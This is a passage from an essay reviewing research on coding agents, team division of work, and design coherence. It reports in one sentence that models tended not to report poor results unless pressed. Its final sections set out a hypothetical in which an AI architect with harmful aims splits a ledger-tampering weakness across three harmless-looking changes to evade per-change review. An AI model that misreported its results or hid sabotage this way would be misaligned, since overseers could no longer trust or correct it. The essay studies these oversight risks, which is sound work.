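On solar, the GPT-5.6 Sol team scored 46.0%, against 66.4% for the single agent. Part of the loss came from an error check that the main agent added, which rejected any quoted text followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file ends that way. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and none caught the mistake.

In what the researchers call a coupling break, an agent changes code that every input passes through, and the new code rejects valid inputs that belong to other features. Such edits caused 15 of the 22 breaks that the researchers could explain in team runs, and 15 of 27 in single-agent runs. Breaks were more frequent and more severe in team runs. Two of the 30 long team runs ended with a program that could not be built, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs.

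Dividing the work was only partly responsible. Only six of the 15 coupling breaks in team runs came from changing or calling a subagent's code. In the other nine, an agent misjudged what the rest of the program needed from a shared piece of code, which a single agent can also do. Two further team runs on solar finished behind the single agent, but mainly because they never got many features to work.

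A Lua interpreter is a clearer example of harm from the division of work itself. It runs code written in Lua, a small programming language. The team's main agent wrote the core, which reads and executes the code, and assigned each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Most of these libraries only have to return a result when the core calls them. For example, a function that converts text to capitals needs only the text.

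Two of the libraries need more than that. The debug library reports which functions are currently running, and the coroutine library lets a function pause and continue later. Both have to call back into the core and use its call stack, the record of functions that have started but not finished. The main agent hadn't provided a way to do this, and no subagent had the job of adding one. The single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of them depended on this missing connection. The single agent scored 94.5%, against 90.1% for the team.

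There was only one run of each kind, and the single agent had four hours while the team had two, so the team might have closed the gap with more time. But the cause resembles the one behind the failed invoice calculation, where no agent was responsible for the rounding rule. The team's run also shows that putting one agent in charge of the whole job isn't enough. The main agent had written the core and divided the work, but it still missed what two of the libraries would need from the core. Under Parnas's approach, the main agent would have settled that interface before assigning the libraries.

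### Many agents to explore and one to write

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks with their own system, in which a lead agent delegates to workers. They varied which stage of the work the lead could delegate. The table shows their results with GPT-5.6 Sol. In these runs, the lead waited for its workers to finish, and every agent had similar advice about planning, writing and checking the program.

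| What the lead delegated | Average score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7% | $0.38 |
| Planning | 63.4% | $1.12 |
| Writing code | 59.6% | $0.78 |
| Checking | 60.0% | $1.07 |
| All three | 63.1% | $2.29 |

A single agent scored 52.1% without the advice, so the advice alone closed about half the gap between a single agent and the best teams. This agrees with what Lyu and colleagues found when they told a single agent to try out the reference program.

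"Planning" in these runs mostly meant exploring. The workers tried out different parts of the reference program and reported what they found. The lead then decided on the structure and wrote the code itself. This is close to Mills's surgical team, and it isn't evidence that several agents can share architectural decisions.

The difference between exploring and writing became clearer in larger teams, where GPT-5.6 Sol led workers running the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores kept rising as the number of planners grew from two to 16, but with workers who wrote code, they stopped rising after four. The workers almost never edited the same file, so overwriting wasn't the reason. As the team grew from two to 16 workers, the average brief shrank from about 1,400 characters to 400, and the workers wrote more of the code. The lead ran the reference program five or six times in its final check, whether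 it had two modules to combine or 16. Samway and colleagues think the extra workers mainly shifted the writing to a weaker model without adding information or checks.

Samway and colleagues usually found the largest gains on easy tasks, while Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones. A likely reason is that a single agent worked for about two minutes per task in the first study and 39 minutes in the second. After two minutes, an agent still has much to discover even in a simple program, but after 39 minutes it has probably found most of what an easy task requires. Neither study tested this explanation.

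Samway and colleagues also tested agents on 16 Python libraries from another benchmark, Commit0, which supplies the file layout, the function names and the tests. Delegating the writing of code helped most there, although single agents already did so well that there was little room to measure a difference. The result is still what Parnas would have expected, since somebody had already divided the program before the workers started.

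### Dividing a program along its dependencies

A main agent normally decides by its own judgement how to divide a program. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, use a calculation instead. A language model first writes a blueprint that lists every file, the functions it contains and the other files it uses. Their system, Co-Coder, then looks for a division *P* of the files among agents that keeps this total low:

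*T*(*P*) = *W*(*P*) + *α* × *C*(*P*).

*W* is the length of the longest chain of work in which each step has to wait for the one before. *C* is the total strength of the dependencies between files that belong to different agents, and *α* sets how much *C* counts compared with time.

Suppose a text editor has four files, each of which takes ten minutes to write. Search depends on Storage with a strength of 8, Menu depends on Spelling with a strength of 8, and Spelling depends on Storage with a strength of 2. If *α* is 1, a single agent has a total of 40, because the work takes 40 minutes and no dependencies run between agents. With four agents, Menu has to wait for Spelling, which has to wait for Storage, so the work takes 30 minutes. All three dependencies run between agents and add 18, for a total of 48. With two agents, one can write Storage and Search while the other writes Spelling and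 Menu. This also takes 30 minutes, but only Spelling's dependency on Storage runs between agents. It adds 2, for a total of 32.

Co-Coder divides a program using an existing method for finding clusters in networks, because a real program has too many possible divisions to try them all. It separately handles the files that a large part of the program depends on, and agents start each file only after the files it depends on are finished.

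On ten small projects, Co-Coder passed 68.1% of the tests, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. On 18 larger ones, it passed 34.1%, compared with 20.1%. Co-Coder took about half as long as the single agent on both sets, and cost 28% less on the small projects and 35% less on the larger ones. A system with one agent for every file did only slightly better than the single agent and cost 44% and 60% more. Where the work is divided therefore seems to matter more than the number of agents.

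These results are much more favourable to teams than those of Lyu and colleagues, who found a small gain at a higher cost. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, which is old and weak by the standards of late 2026, and a weak model may benefit more from working on a few files at a time. Another may be that Co-Coder's agents wrote the files in order of dependency, while the single agent chose its own order. A single agent that followed the same order, with a new conversation for each group of files, might have gained just as much, but the comparison didn't include one.

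The projects with the most dependencies per file showed the largest improvement, although Brooks would have expected those to be the hardest to divide. Co-Coder handles them partly by dividing the work less, since it assigns closely connected files to one agent. If almost every file depends on almost every other, it puts them all in one group, and a single agent writes the whole program.

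## Whether tests and reviews can show that a design has lost its coherence

Most comparisons of single agents and teams score the finished program with tests. Tests would be enough if a loss of conceptual integrity soon made one fail, because an orchestrator could then divide a design freely and have agents repair whatever broke. But if the loss is visible only in the program as a whole, every agent can complete its task correctly while the design becomes less coherent.

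### Three ways to store a date

Suppose a company that hires out tools asks AI agents to add ten features to its program. A different agent builds and tests each feature, and nobody has decided how the program should store dates. The agents end up with three formats:

| Format | 3 April 2026 | Features that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Text, year first | 2026-04-03 | Bookings, returns, repairs, stock checks |
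| Text, day first | 03/04/2026 | Invoices, deposits, refunds |
| Seconds since the start of 1970 | 1775174400 | Reminders, messages, late fees |

Each feature has 12 tests, which save dates and read them back through that feature's own code. All 120 pass. Another 20 tests follow a hire from booking to payment, and these pass too, because every feature displays its own dates correctly.

The eleventh request is for a page that lists everything due on a chosen day. Suppose the page takes an agent 20 minutes, plus 10 for each date format it has to search and 3 for each feature whose format it has to look up. When the program had four features, which all wrote the year first, the page would have taken 42 minutes. With seven features and two formats it would have taken 61, and with ten features and three formats it takes 80. If all ten features had used one date module, the agent would have had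 nothing to look up and would have needed 30 minutes.

A careless agent could also finish in 30 minutes by assuming that every date has the year first. The page would then leave out six of the ten features. The agent's tests would still pass if all the dates in its test data had the year first, much as the one-line test programs did not reveal the broken imports in the Solidity compiler. Even a careful agent could mishandle the third format, which counts seconds in universal time. A reminder for 23:30 on 3 April in New York falls on 4 April in universal time, so it could appear on the wrong day.

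A test that used data from all ten features would reveal both mistakes, but only someone who suspected that the features were inconsistent would think to write it.

### What the usual measures count

Engineers also have ways to measure a program's structure without running it, and they can record how much work each change takes. For the hire program, these would give the following results:

| Measure | What it counts | Result for the hire program |
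|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Links between parts | Fewer than with a shared date module |
| Duplication | Passages of code that are nearly the same | Little, because the agents wrote different code for the same purpose |
| Complexity | Branches in each function | Low, because each date function is short |
| Forbidden dependencies | Links that break a written rule | None, unless somebody has already made a rule about dates |
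| Effort | Time, tokens or files that a change takes | Higher, but only for changes that involve several features' dates |

The worse design even scores better on the dependency count. If the ten features have no other links, the program's propagation cost is 10% (10/100). Adding a date module that all ten use would raise it to 17% (21/121), because a change to that module could affect every feature.

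Studies of real programs can also miss a loss of coherence. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compares 74 Java projects that adopted coding agents with 77 similar ones that did not. In the six months after adoption, the adopters' code grew 12.8% more than the other group's, but the number of structural faults, such as circular dependencies, hardly changed. Faults per line therefore fell, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn that this doesn't mean the architecture improved. They also point out that dependencies can't show whether code follows the intended design. He and colleagues had earlier found that complexity rose by 41% in projects that adopted Cursor, so agents may be writing more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them.

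### Writing the concepts down

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, tried to make a program's ideas explicit enough to check. In *The Essence of Software* (2021), he describes a program as a set of concepts, each with a purpose, stored information and actions. The trash in a file manager, for example, exists so that users can undo a deletion. It keeps a list of deleted files, and its actions are to delete, restore and empty. Jackson adds a short scenario to show how the concept achieves its purpose. A user who deletes a file can restore it until somebody empties the trash.

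Designers can then check each concept on the list. It should have one purpose, which no other concept shares, and it should still follow its own rules when a program combines it with other concepts. For example, if a new clean-up feature permanently removed deleted files whenever the disk was full, the trash would no longer work as its scenario describes, even if the clean-up feature passed all its tests.

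In the hire program, somebody would have to define a "hire day", including when it starts and in which time zone. A reviewer could then see that reminders follow a different definition from bookings. The reviewer might still miss the three formats, because Jackson's concepts describe behaviour that users experience, and two formats can behave identically. The method turns Brooks's idea into a checklist, but whoever uses it still has to understand the whole program and be able to tell when two agents have invented the same concept under different names.

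### Agents' code after repeated changes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents keep extending their own code. It has 196 steps across 36 problems. At each step, an agent with no memory of earlier conversations receives a new request and the program from the previous step. The requests describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the internal structure. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python code, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. If it designs the first version only for Python, it will have to rewrite much of it.

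Orlanski and colleagues measure erosion, the extent to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few large functions. They score each function by multiplying its complexity by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total score that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. For example, if a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 4, the large function scores 200 and the small ones score 20 each, so the program's erosion is 50%. The researchers also measure verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

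Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 Python projects written mostly by people, where it rose in 53% of cases. The speed of decay is harder to compare, because an agent's step adds a feature to a small new program, while a human step is the gap between two sampled versions of a program that may be years old.

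It is less clear that erosion made the programs harder to extend. The average cost per step more than doubled from the first step to the last, but the programs had also grown. Giving GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid reduced erosion in its programs from 49% to 21%, but the share of steps at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion had been the main cause of failure, the cleaner programs should have passed more often.

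*Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (Sagenschneider, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. Claude Opus 4.8 made 60 successive changes to two versions of one program. Agents worked more cheaply and quickly on the version that kept its business rules in fewer places than on the one that spread them across many small functions. Sagenschneider works for OfficeFloor, which makes the framework used in the slower version, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias towards the employer's product.

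In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that tests may be enough to show that a design has lost its coherence. They took 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code they had written for the earlier tasks. Over 1,996 pairs, the agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass.

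The gap disappeared when the agents' earlier code passed all the earlier tests. In those 619 pairs, agents did 2.7 points better when building on their own code than on the developers' code, with a margin of error from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents make later work harder mainly by leaving tests failing, and that their code is otherwise no harder to build on than the developers'.

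That conclusion is sound for short sequences, but the hire program ended up with three date formats only after ten features had been added. Half the projects had fewer than 1,750 lines of Python, and a typical task changed 17 lines. The 619 pairs also come from cases where the agents' earlier work had gone well, so they provide little evidence about programs where that work had gone badly.

In one of the failures, a narrow repair passed its tests but caused trouble later. A scheduling program had to work with Python 3, which had dropped a name the code used. The developers defined the old name once for the whole module, while the agent replaced it only in the function the task mentioned. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the module contained new code that used the old name, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version. The comparison is slightly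 unfair to the agent, because developers had written the new code for their own version, where the name still existed.

*Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026) is closer to the hire program example. Three models each built ten features of a small Python package and then received an unannounced eleventh request. Only one of the 315 runs ended with an earlier function still broken. More often, agents left out a feature or applied a permission rule inconsistently. For example, a view meant to be read-only could block the user from opening a case but still let them approve handing one over. This loss of conceptual integrity appeared only when a new request added actions that the read-only rule had to cover.

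The experiment grew out of Servera Bondroit's project, in which agents completed 47 issues in five days and their checks passed, but nobody could sign in. One test of the whole program would have caught that. Such tests take little effort and protect against obvious failures, though they can't show that a program's design is coherent.

### What AI reviewers notice

A reviewer can object to a change that passes every test. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,787 design constraints from developers' discussions in six projects and links them to 495 issues. On the easier of its two sets of issues, agents' solutions passed the tests 70 to 76% of the time. Across both sets, they satisfied the design constraints only 33 to 50% of the time, according to an AI judge. Solutions that passed the tests were hardly more likely to satisfy the constraints than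 those that failed.

In one case, developers of the web framework Django accepted a simple way to remove duplicate results, then reversed the change because it failed with the PostgreSQL database. Years later, an agent using Gemini 3 Pro proposed the same solution and passed the tests. A test with PostgreSQL would have caught this mistake, so some "design" failures are gaps in testing. But even when Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant constraints, the share of violations fell by at most 6.4 percentage points and stayed above 30%, so writing a rule down evidently doesn't ensure that an agent follows it.

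AI models can be good at detecting violations of a design decision that is explicit and visible in the code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 980 recorded decisions from 109 projects. The best were over 90% accurate in the sample that experts checked, but the models did worse on decisions that depended on several modules or on missing context. They usually received only the five pieces of code most similar to the decision, which makes faults involving distant parts of the program hard to find. Larger models that can read more of the program might do much better.

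Choosing between two workable designs is harder still. In the Linux kernel, for example, one function clears a block of memory faster, while another lets the computer respond to other tasks in the meantime. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) finds choices of this kind in about 60% of the 600 review discussions it samples. The study then tests AI reviewers on 79 choices that human reviewers had raised. With partial matches counted as half, Sashiko, a reviewer built for the kernel, found 36% of these choices, and 15% of its comments matched one. A new system that consults past design discussions found 41%, and 19% of its comments matched one.

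These scores probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because a sensible comment counted as wrong if no human had made it. Most of the tests also used GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the new system scored 65% for finding the choices.

All three studies assess each proposed change or recorded decision on its own. In the hire program, each of the ten features would look reasonable by itself. A reviewer could object to the fifth, which introduced the second date format, only if they knew or looked up how the first four stored dates.

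### Whether agents can repair a design

An agent told only to improve a program tends to make superficial changes, such as renaming variables. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, gave an agent 24,620 short programs, with and without a tool that scores code and lists its faults. With the tool, the agent made more structural changes, and the share of programs it improved without breaking them rose by 21 to 26 percentage points. But the agent also introduced new coupling and used three to five times as many tokens. The study judged success by the tool's own score, and one of the researchers works for the tool's maker, CodeScene. Each program was a single file, so the agent had no architecture to repair.

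Repeatedly asking agents to restructure code doesn't seem to help. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), five models received ten such requests in a row for code that was already fairly clean. Most of the improvement came in the first round. Later rounds added code and increased coupling, and the agents often resumed editing after they had stopped.

Results on larger programs vary. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) reports modest and uneven gains when Codex restructured several programs with GPT-5.6 Sol. It contrasts these with an industrial project that raised a 300,000-line program from 5.6 to 10 on CodeScene's ten-point scale, after considerable work by engineers. *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (2026) reports that AI wrote hundreds of tests for a badly organised program, then successfully rearranged it into layers without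 changing what it did. The models tended not to report poor results unless someone pressed them.

Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin tested whether restructuring code helps with later work by having agents tidy it after every feature in some runs. Tidying removed overly complex functions but raised the final test score by only 1.2 points compared with giving agents more time, though scores without tidying were already within about 3 points of the maximum. With Gemini, agents that had tidied completed the eleventh request in 8 of 21 runs, compared with 16 of 21 when an agent had reviewed each feature without editing it. The experiment covered a single package, so it can't establish that reviewing is generally better than tidying.

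The hire program suggests one reason why tidying may help less than expected. An agent that tries to reduce complexity and duplication has no reason to change the date formats, because they are fine by those measures.

### Cheap features and cheap rebuilding

Agents may also make incoherence more common by making features easier to add. Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, says that software built with agents grows "little weird bumps in funny different directions". Programmers used to drop an odd idea if it would take a week, but an hour's work is much easier to justify. Willison's interviewer compared the result to the Winchester Mystery House, a Californian mansion whose owner kept adding rooms for decades. Willison's account is an experienced programmer's impression, not a measurement, but it agrees with McKinney's view that refusing features has become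 more important.

On the other hand, incoherence may do much less harm than it did in 1975. Nobody could have afforded to rebuild OS/360 to correct its design. If an agent can rewrite a program in a day, the program's owner could tolerate three date formats until they became a nuisance and then have it rebuilt. Agents can also work through messy code quickly. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares agents' work on original and cleaned-up versions of the same programs. In one task, the clean-up reduced the text an agent had to read by 35%. In another, it added helper functions but left the original logic in place, so the agent had more code to deal with and could not navigate it any more easily.

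*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* gives two good objections to rebuilding. Users come to depend on behaviour that nobody promised them, such as the order of items in a list, and a new version may change it by accident. The new code also hasn't been through the reviews and real use that the old code survived, so somebody has to check it from the beginning. Rebuilding therefore becomes quick only if checking does too. Suppose an agent takes 100 minutes to rewrite the hire program's dates and a person takes 200 minutes to check the result. An agent ten times as fast would reduce the total only from 300 minutes to 210, because the checking would still take 200.

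*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to have agents redo old repairs in open-source projects and compare how quickly faults accumulate in the agents' and the developers' versions. The comparison would use structural measures, which would reveal little about problems like the date formats.

A more direct test would start with two versions of one program that behave identically, one with a single date module and one with three formats. Agents would make the same 20 changes to each, and some of these changes would involve dates. A third group would start with the three formats but rebuild the program from its requirements after every five changes. The researchers would record four things:

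- the total cost of the changes, including the time people spend checking them;
- the number of modules that each change affects;
- the errors that appear in hidden tests of several features together;
- the behaviour that users relied on and that a change or rebuild altered by accident.

If cheap rebuilding makes incoherence harmless, the third group should cost no more and make no more errors than the first. If only changes involving dates cost more in the version with three formats, its owner could reasonably wait to repair it until such changes became common. The case for protecting coherence from the start would be strongest if that version also produced more errors that the agents' own tests missed, because its owner would then have no warning of when to rebuild.

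## Whether a person can hold the design or an AI must

Tests and structural measures can miss an inconsistency such as the three date formats, so a program may need a person or an AI that knows the design well enough to notice one. A person could set the architecture and give agents the rest of the work, or an AI that knows the whole program could decide what fits. An AI could also propose the architecture while a person decides on a few rules that every part must follow. The choice affects how well the program fits together and how much control people keep over the AI systems that build it.

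### The safety case for a human architect

The safety argument comes from proposals older than coding agents. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, looked for ways to get useful work from a very capable AI without giving it a goal of its own. His *Approval-directed agents* (2014) describes an AI that chooses each action by predicting how highly a person would rate that action after long thought. The AI can still do complicated work, but the long-range planning comes from the person's judgement.

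A person can't reliably rate work that is too hard for them to understand. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, proposes a way around this. A person divides a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the AI and combines the answers. The researchers then train the AI to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses the improved AI to help with harder questions. The method worked on small algorithmic puzzles, but a fixed procedure, rather than a person, decided how to divide each question. The experiments therefore didn't test whether people can find good divisions for harder problems such as software design.

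Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its "Comprehensive AI Services" are systems that each do a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time, as a translation service does. Drexler argues that a large enough collection of these services could do whatever people want from a single superintelligent agent, including developing new AI. People would set the aims and choose among the results.

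A person might decide how the modules of a payment system fit together, then ask an agent to write one function that returns the earlier result if the same payment arrives twice. The agent may need an hour, and a test can show whether it has succeeded. The agent doesn't have to plan for what happens to the program next month. If its aims were subtly wrong, it would have little opportunity to act on them, because it sees only a small part of the system and its task soon ends. An agent can still delete a database in seconds, but short tasks make a long, hidden plan harder to carry out.

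Neither proposal requires a human architect. In Christiano's, the person sees the answers to the smaller questions, much as an orchestrator sees its subagents' summaries, and may never see the whole design. In Drexler's, AI services can design systems as long as people choose among the designs. The case for a human architect also needs Conway's point that dividing the work already rules out some designs. A person who leaves the division to an AI has therefore given up a large part of the decision.

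### How much code a person can follow

Under this arrangement, agents write code faster than a person can follow it. Willison says a programmer working without AI finishes 50 or 60 lines of code on most days and 200 on an incredibly good one. With agents, Willison can produce code a hundred times faster but can't keep up with it all. The suggested solution is to keep a team of engineers and divide the code among them. That would help each engineer understand one part, but none of them would know the whole design, which is the original problem.

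An engineer who carefully read 300 lines an hour, for 40 hours a week, would need more than 83 weeks to read the million lines that Cursor's agents wrote in one week. Watching several agents at once doesn't help much. Osmani points out in *Your parallel Agent limit* that four agents can build four features in the time one agent takes to build one, but the person still has to evaluate them one after another.

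Many organisations seem to have this problem already. Díaz and colleagues cite a report on more than 10,000 developers by Faros AI, a company that analyses engineering teams' data. The report associates AI adoption with 98% more merged pull requests, 91% longer review times and 9% more defects per developer. Teams that adopted AI may have differed in other ways, and some of the longer review time may be time spent waiting rather than reviewing.

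A team can lose its understanding of even a modest-sized program. In *Fragments*, notes from a retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks, Fowler (2026) quotes an example from Margaret-Anne Storey, who researches software teams. By the seventh or eighth week of a course she taught, one student team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students first blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey calls this cognitive debt. Fowler prefers to call the underlying problem ignorance, and to use "debt" for the choice it creates between accepting that every change will be harder and stopping to study the program. The students resemble Naur's group B, except that they had lost the theory of their own program. Students in a hurry could also lose track of a design before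 AI existed, so we can't tell from this example how much of the trouble agents cause.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured the effect on smaller pieces of code. In the study, 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short Java method by themselves and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then put four errors into each method, and five into a third that the participants hadn't seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. On average, AI saved them about ten minutes of programming and added 30 seconds to the later search for errors, so on a task this small the time saved outweighed the lost understanding. Three participants saw little difference in the experiment but expected a larger one with bigger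 tasks.

The loss was greater when an agent edited the code directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses, some with an agent and others with a chatbot that gave only general snippets of code. Students with the agent finished sooner and submitted more accurate programs, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Among the agent's users, those who knew less about web programming submitted equally accurate code but understood it less well. A working program is therefore poor evidence that whoever submitted it understands it. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model. Newer ones might explain their work better, though they also write far more at a time.

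Even experienced developers can't always explain the code they write with AI. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) studied ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot on a program they didn't know. One passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another passed few tests but explained the solution well.

These experiments show fairly convincingly that people understand code less well when an AI writes it. They don't show that people can no longer hold an architecture, because none of the participants was given one. A human architect doesn't need to read every line, any more than Brooks's master architect did, but does have to notice when a detail inside one module matters elsewhere, as the stored prices did in the shop program. Programmers used to learn such details by writing the code, and it is not obvious how an architect who only approves changes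 would learn them.

### The case for a single AI

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, published the best-known argument for leaving the decisions to one AI. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025), Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan imagines two subagents splitting the job of copying Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. One makes a background that looks like a different game, and the other makes a bird that doesn't move like the original. Floyd recounts in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that giving both subagents the full request also fails, because they still can't see each other's work and may choose visual styles that don't match.

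Yan's explanation is that every action contains unstated decisions. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the article, agents should therefore share the full record of their work, not just messages about it. A few months later, in *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan compared passing a job between agents to a game of telephone. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to have a single agent do everything in order. This is Brooks's argument with an AI as the one mind, and the experiments on pairs of agents with different requests later supported it well.

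Yan limited the original verdict to 2025 and has since revised it. In April 2026, Cognition reported success with a narrower system in which several agents contribute ideas but "writes stay single-threaded", so only one agent changes the code. For example, another agent reviews each proposed change and finds two bugs on average, 58% of them severe, according to ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*. Cognition was also running teams of agents under a managing agent on week-long jobs, though the models still had difficulty delegating and communicating.

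*Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026) describes the company's latest product, an AI manager that runs a team of Devin agents for days or weeks. If a user asks for an Android version of an iPhone app, the manager divides the work, assigns it and keeps the Android app up to date as the iPhone app changes. Cognition has evidently dropped its objection to using many agents, but it has kept the idea that one AI should remember the whole project. That AI now directs other agents instead of writing all the code.

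Whether an AI can hold the design of a large program depends partly on how much it can read. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens when it appeared in 2023, and a year later Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take a million. If a line of code uses about ten tokens, that is an increase from about 800 lines to 100,000. Carlini's compiler would just about fit in the larger window, and Cursor's browser would need at least ten of them. The largest programs are still too big for a single window, as Osmani points out. But an agent can search the code for what it needs, as a programmer does, so the window doesn't set a strict limit.

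Reading code is easier than understanding how it fits together. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) gave agents artificial programs of increasing size. The agents stayed nearly perfect at jobs such as finding and removing unused functions, because they could write small scripts to search the code. They did much worse when they had to move everything two classes shared into a third class while keeping every difference. Their accuracy fell as the classes grew, even though the necessary edits stayed small. The agents relied too much on names and had trouble with differences of a single line. Whoever holds the design has to make the same kind of comparison when two agents have written similar code for one purpose. The study's strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the best available, so the point at which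 agents fail has probably moved.

### What task length says about an AI architect

The figures most often used to show that AI can handle long projects come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would pass a working month of 160 hours in about nine months.

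This progress is impressive, but the human times come from people who know little about the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor. A contractor may spend much of the 27 hours learning what the program's architect already knows. The figure therefore shows that an AI can learn an unfamiliar program and finish a substantial job in it, but it is weaker evidence about whether the AI could keep a design coherent through a year of changes.

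The trend seems more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that one plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. The tasks behind the two sets of figures differ too much for either set to simply replace the other.

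Architecture also depends on judgements that no automatic test can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tried some tasks of this kind, asking models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. That is a small sample from another field, but it resembles an architect's work more closely than a coding puzzle does. An AI can probably already keep track of more details of a 100,000-line program than any person can, but there is much less evidence that it chooses good architectures for unfamiliar programs.

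### What people give up when an AI holds the design

If an AI holds the design, the system that people are trying to supervise makes the decisions that affect the whole program. The usual safeguard is for a person to approve each change, but that person can approve every change without ever judging the design as a whole.

A payment company's AI architect might, for example, propose three changes over three weeks. The first lets the program correct its ledger, the record of all payments, whenever the ledger doesn't match a bank statement. The second lets staff upload a missing statement by hand, and the third saves space by deleting uploaded statements after 30 days. Each change is reasonable by itself, and a reviewer would probably approve all three. Together, though, they let anyone who uploads a false statement change the ledger, and the program then deletes the evidence within a month.

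The AI could do this by mistake, as human architects do. But an AI with harmful aims could do it on purpose, choosing how to divide the weakness among changes that look unrelated. The reviewer could ask the AI how the changes affect each other, but would then be relying on the system being supervised to describe its own work. A second AI could check that description if it also knew the whole program and didn't share the first one's blind spots or aims.

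Products such as Devin Bots make the shift easy to overlook. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, told Shao that "it's always up to the human where we're driving to". A person can set the goal and still leave the AI to choose the architecture. A Bot contacts people when it needs a decision, so the Bot judges which decisions need a person. Users can also ask for a video of the Bot testing its work, which could show a payment going through but not that a false bank statement can rewrite the ledger.

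Still, an AI could know a design without having a long assignment. Each time somebody proposed a change, an AI could read the code and the design documents in a new conversation, say whether the change fitted the design, and stop. That would keep much of what Drexler wanted from bounded services. A fresh start can also help, as it did in some of the long runs with Codex. But the design would have to survive in documents, which Naur thought impossible.

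An AI also doesn't need authority to be useful. In Mills's surgical team, the copilot knew all the code but had no power to decide. An AI could take that role beside a human surgeon, but this protects people only while the surgeon understands the design well enough to disagree. Once only the AI knows the design, its advice is hard to distinguish from a decision.

### Specification-driven development

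Specification-driven development could support the shared arrangement, in which people decide the rules and agents work within them. As Díaz and colleagues describe it, the specification is the main product. A team keeps it under version control, and agents derive the code, tests and documentation from it. In "vibe coding", by contrast, a person talks to an AI and accepts whatever seems to work. Nobody keeps the conversation, so nobody can later explain why the code is there.

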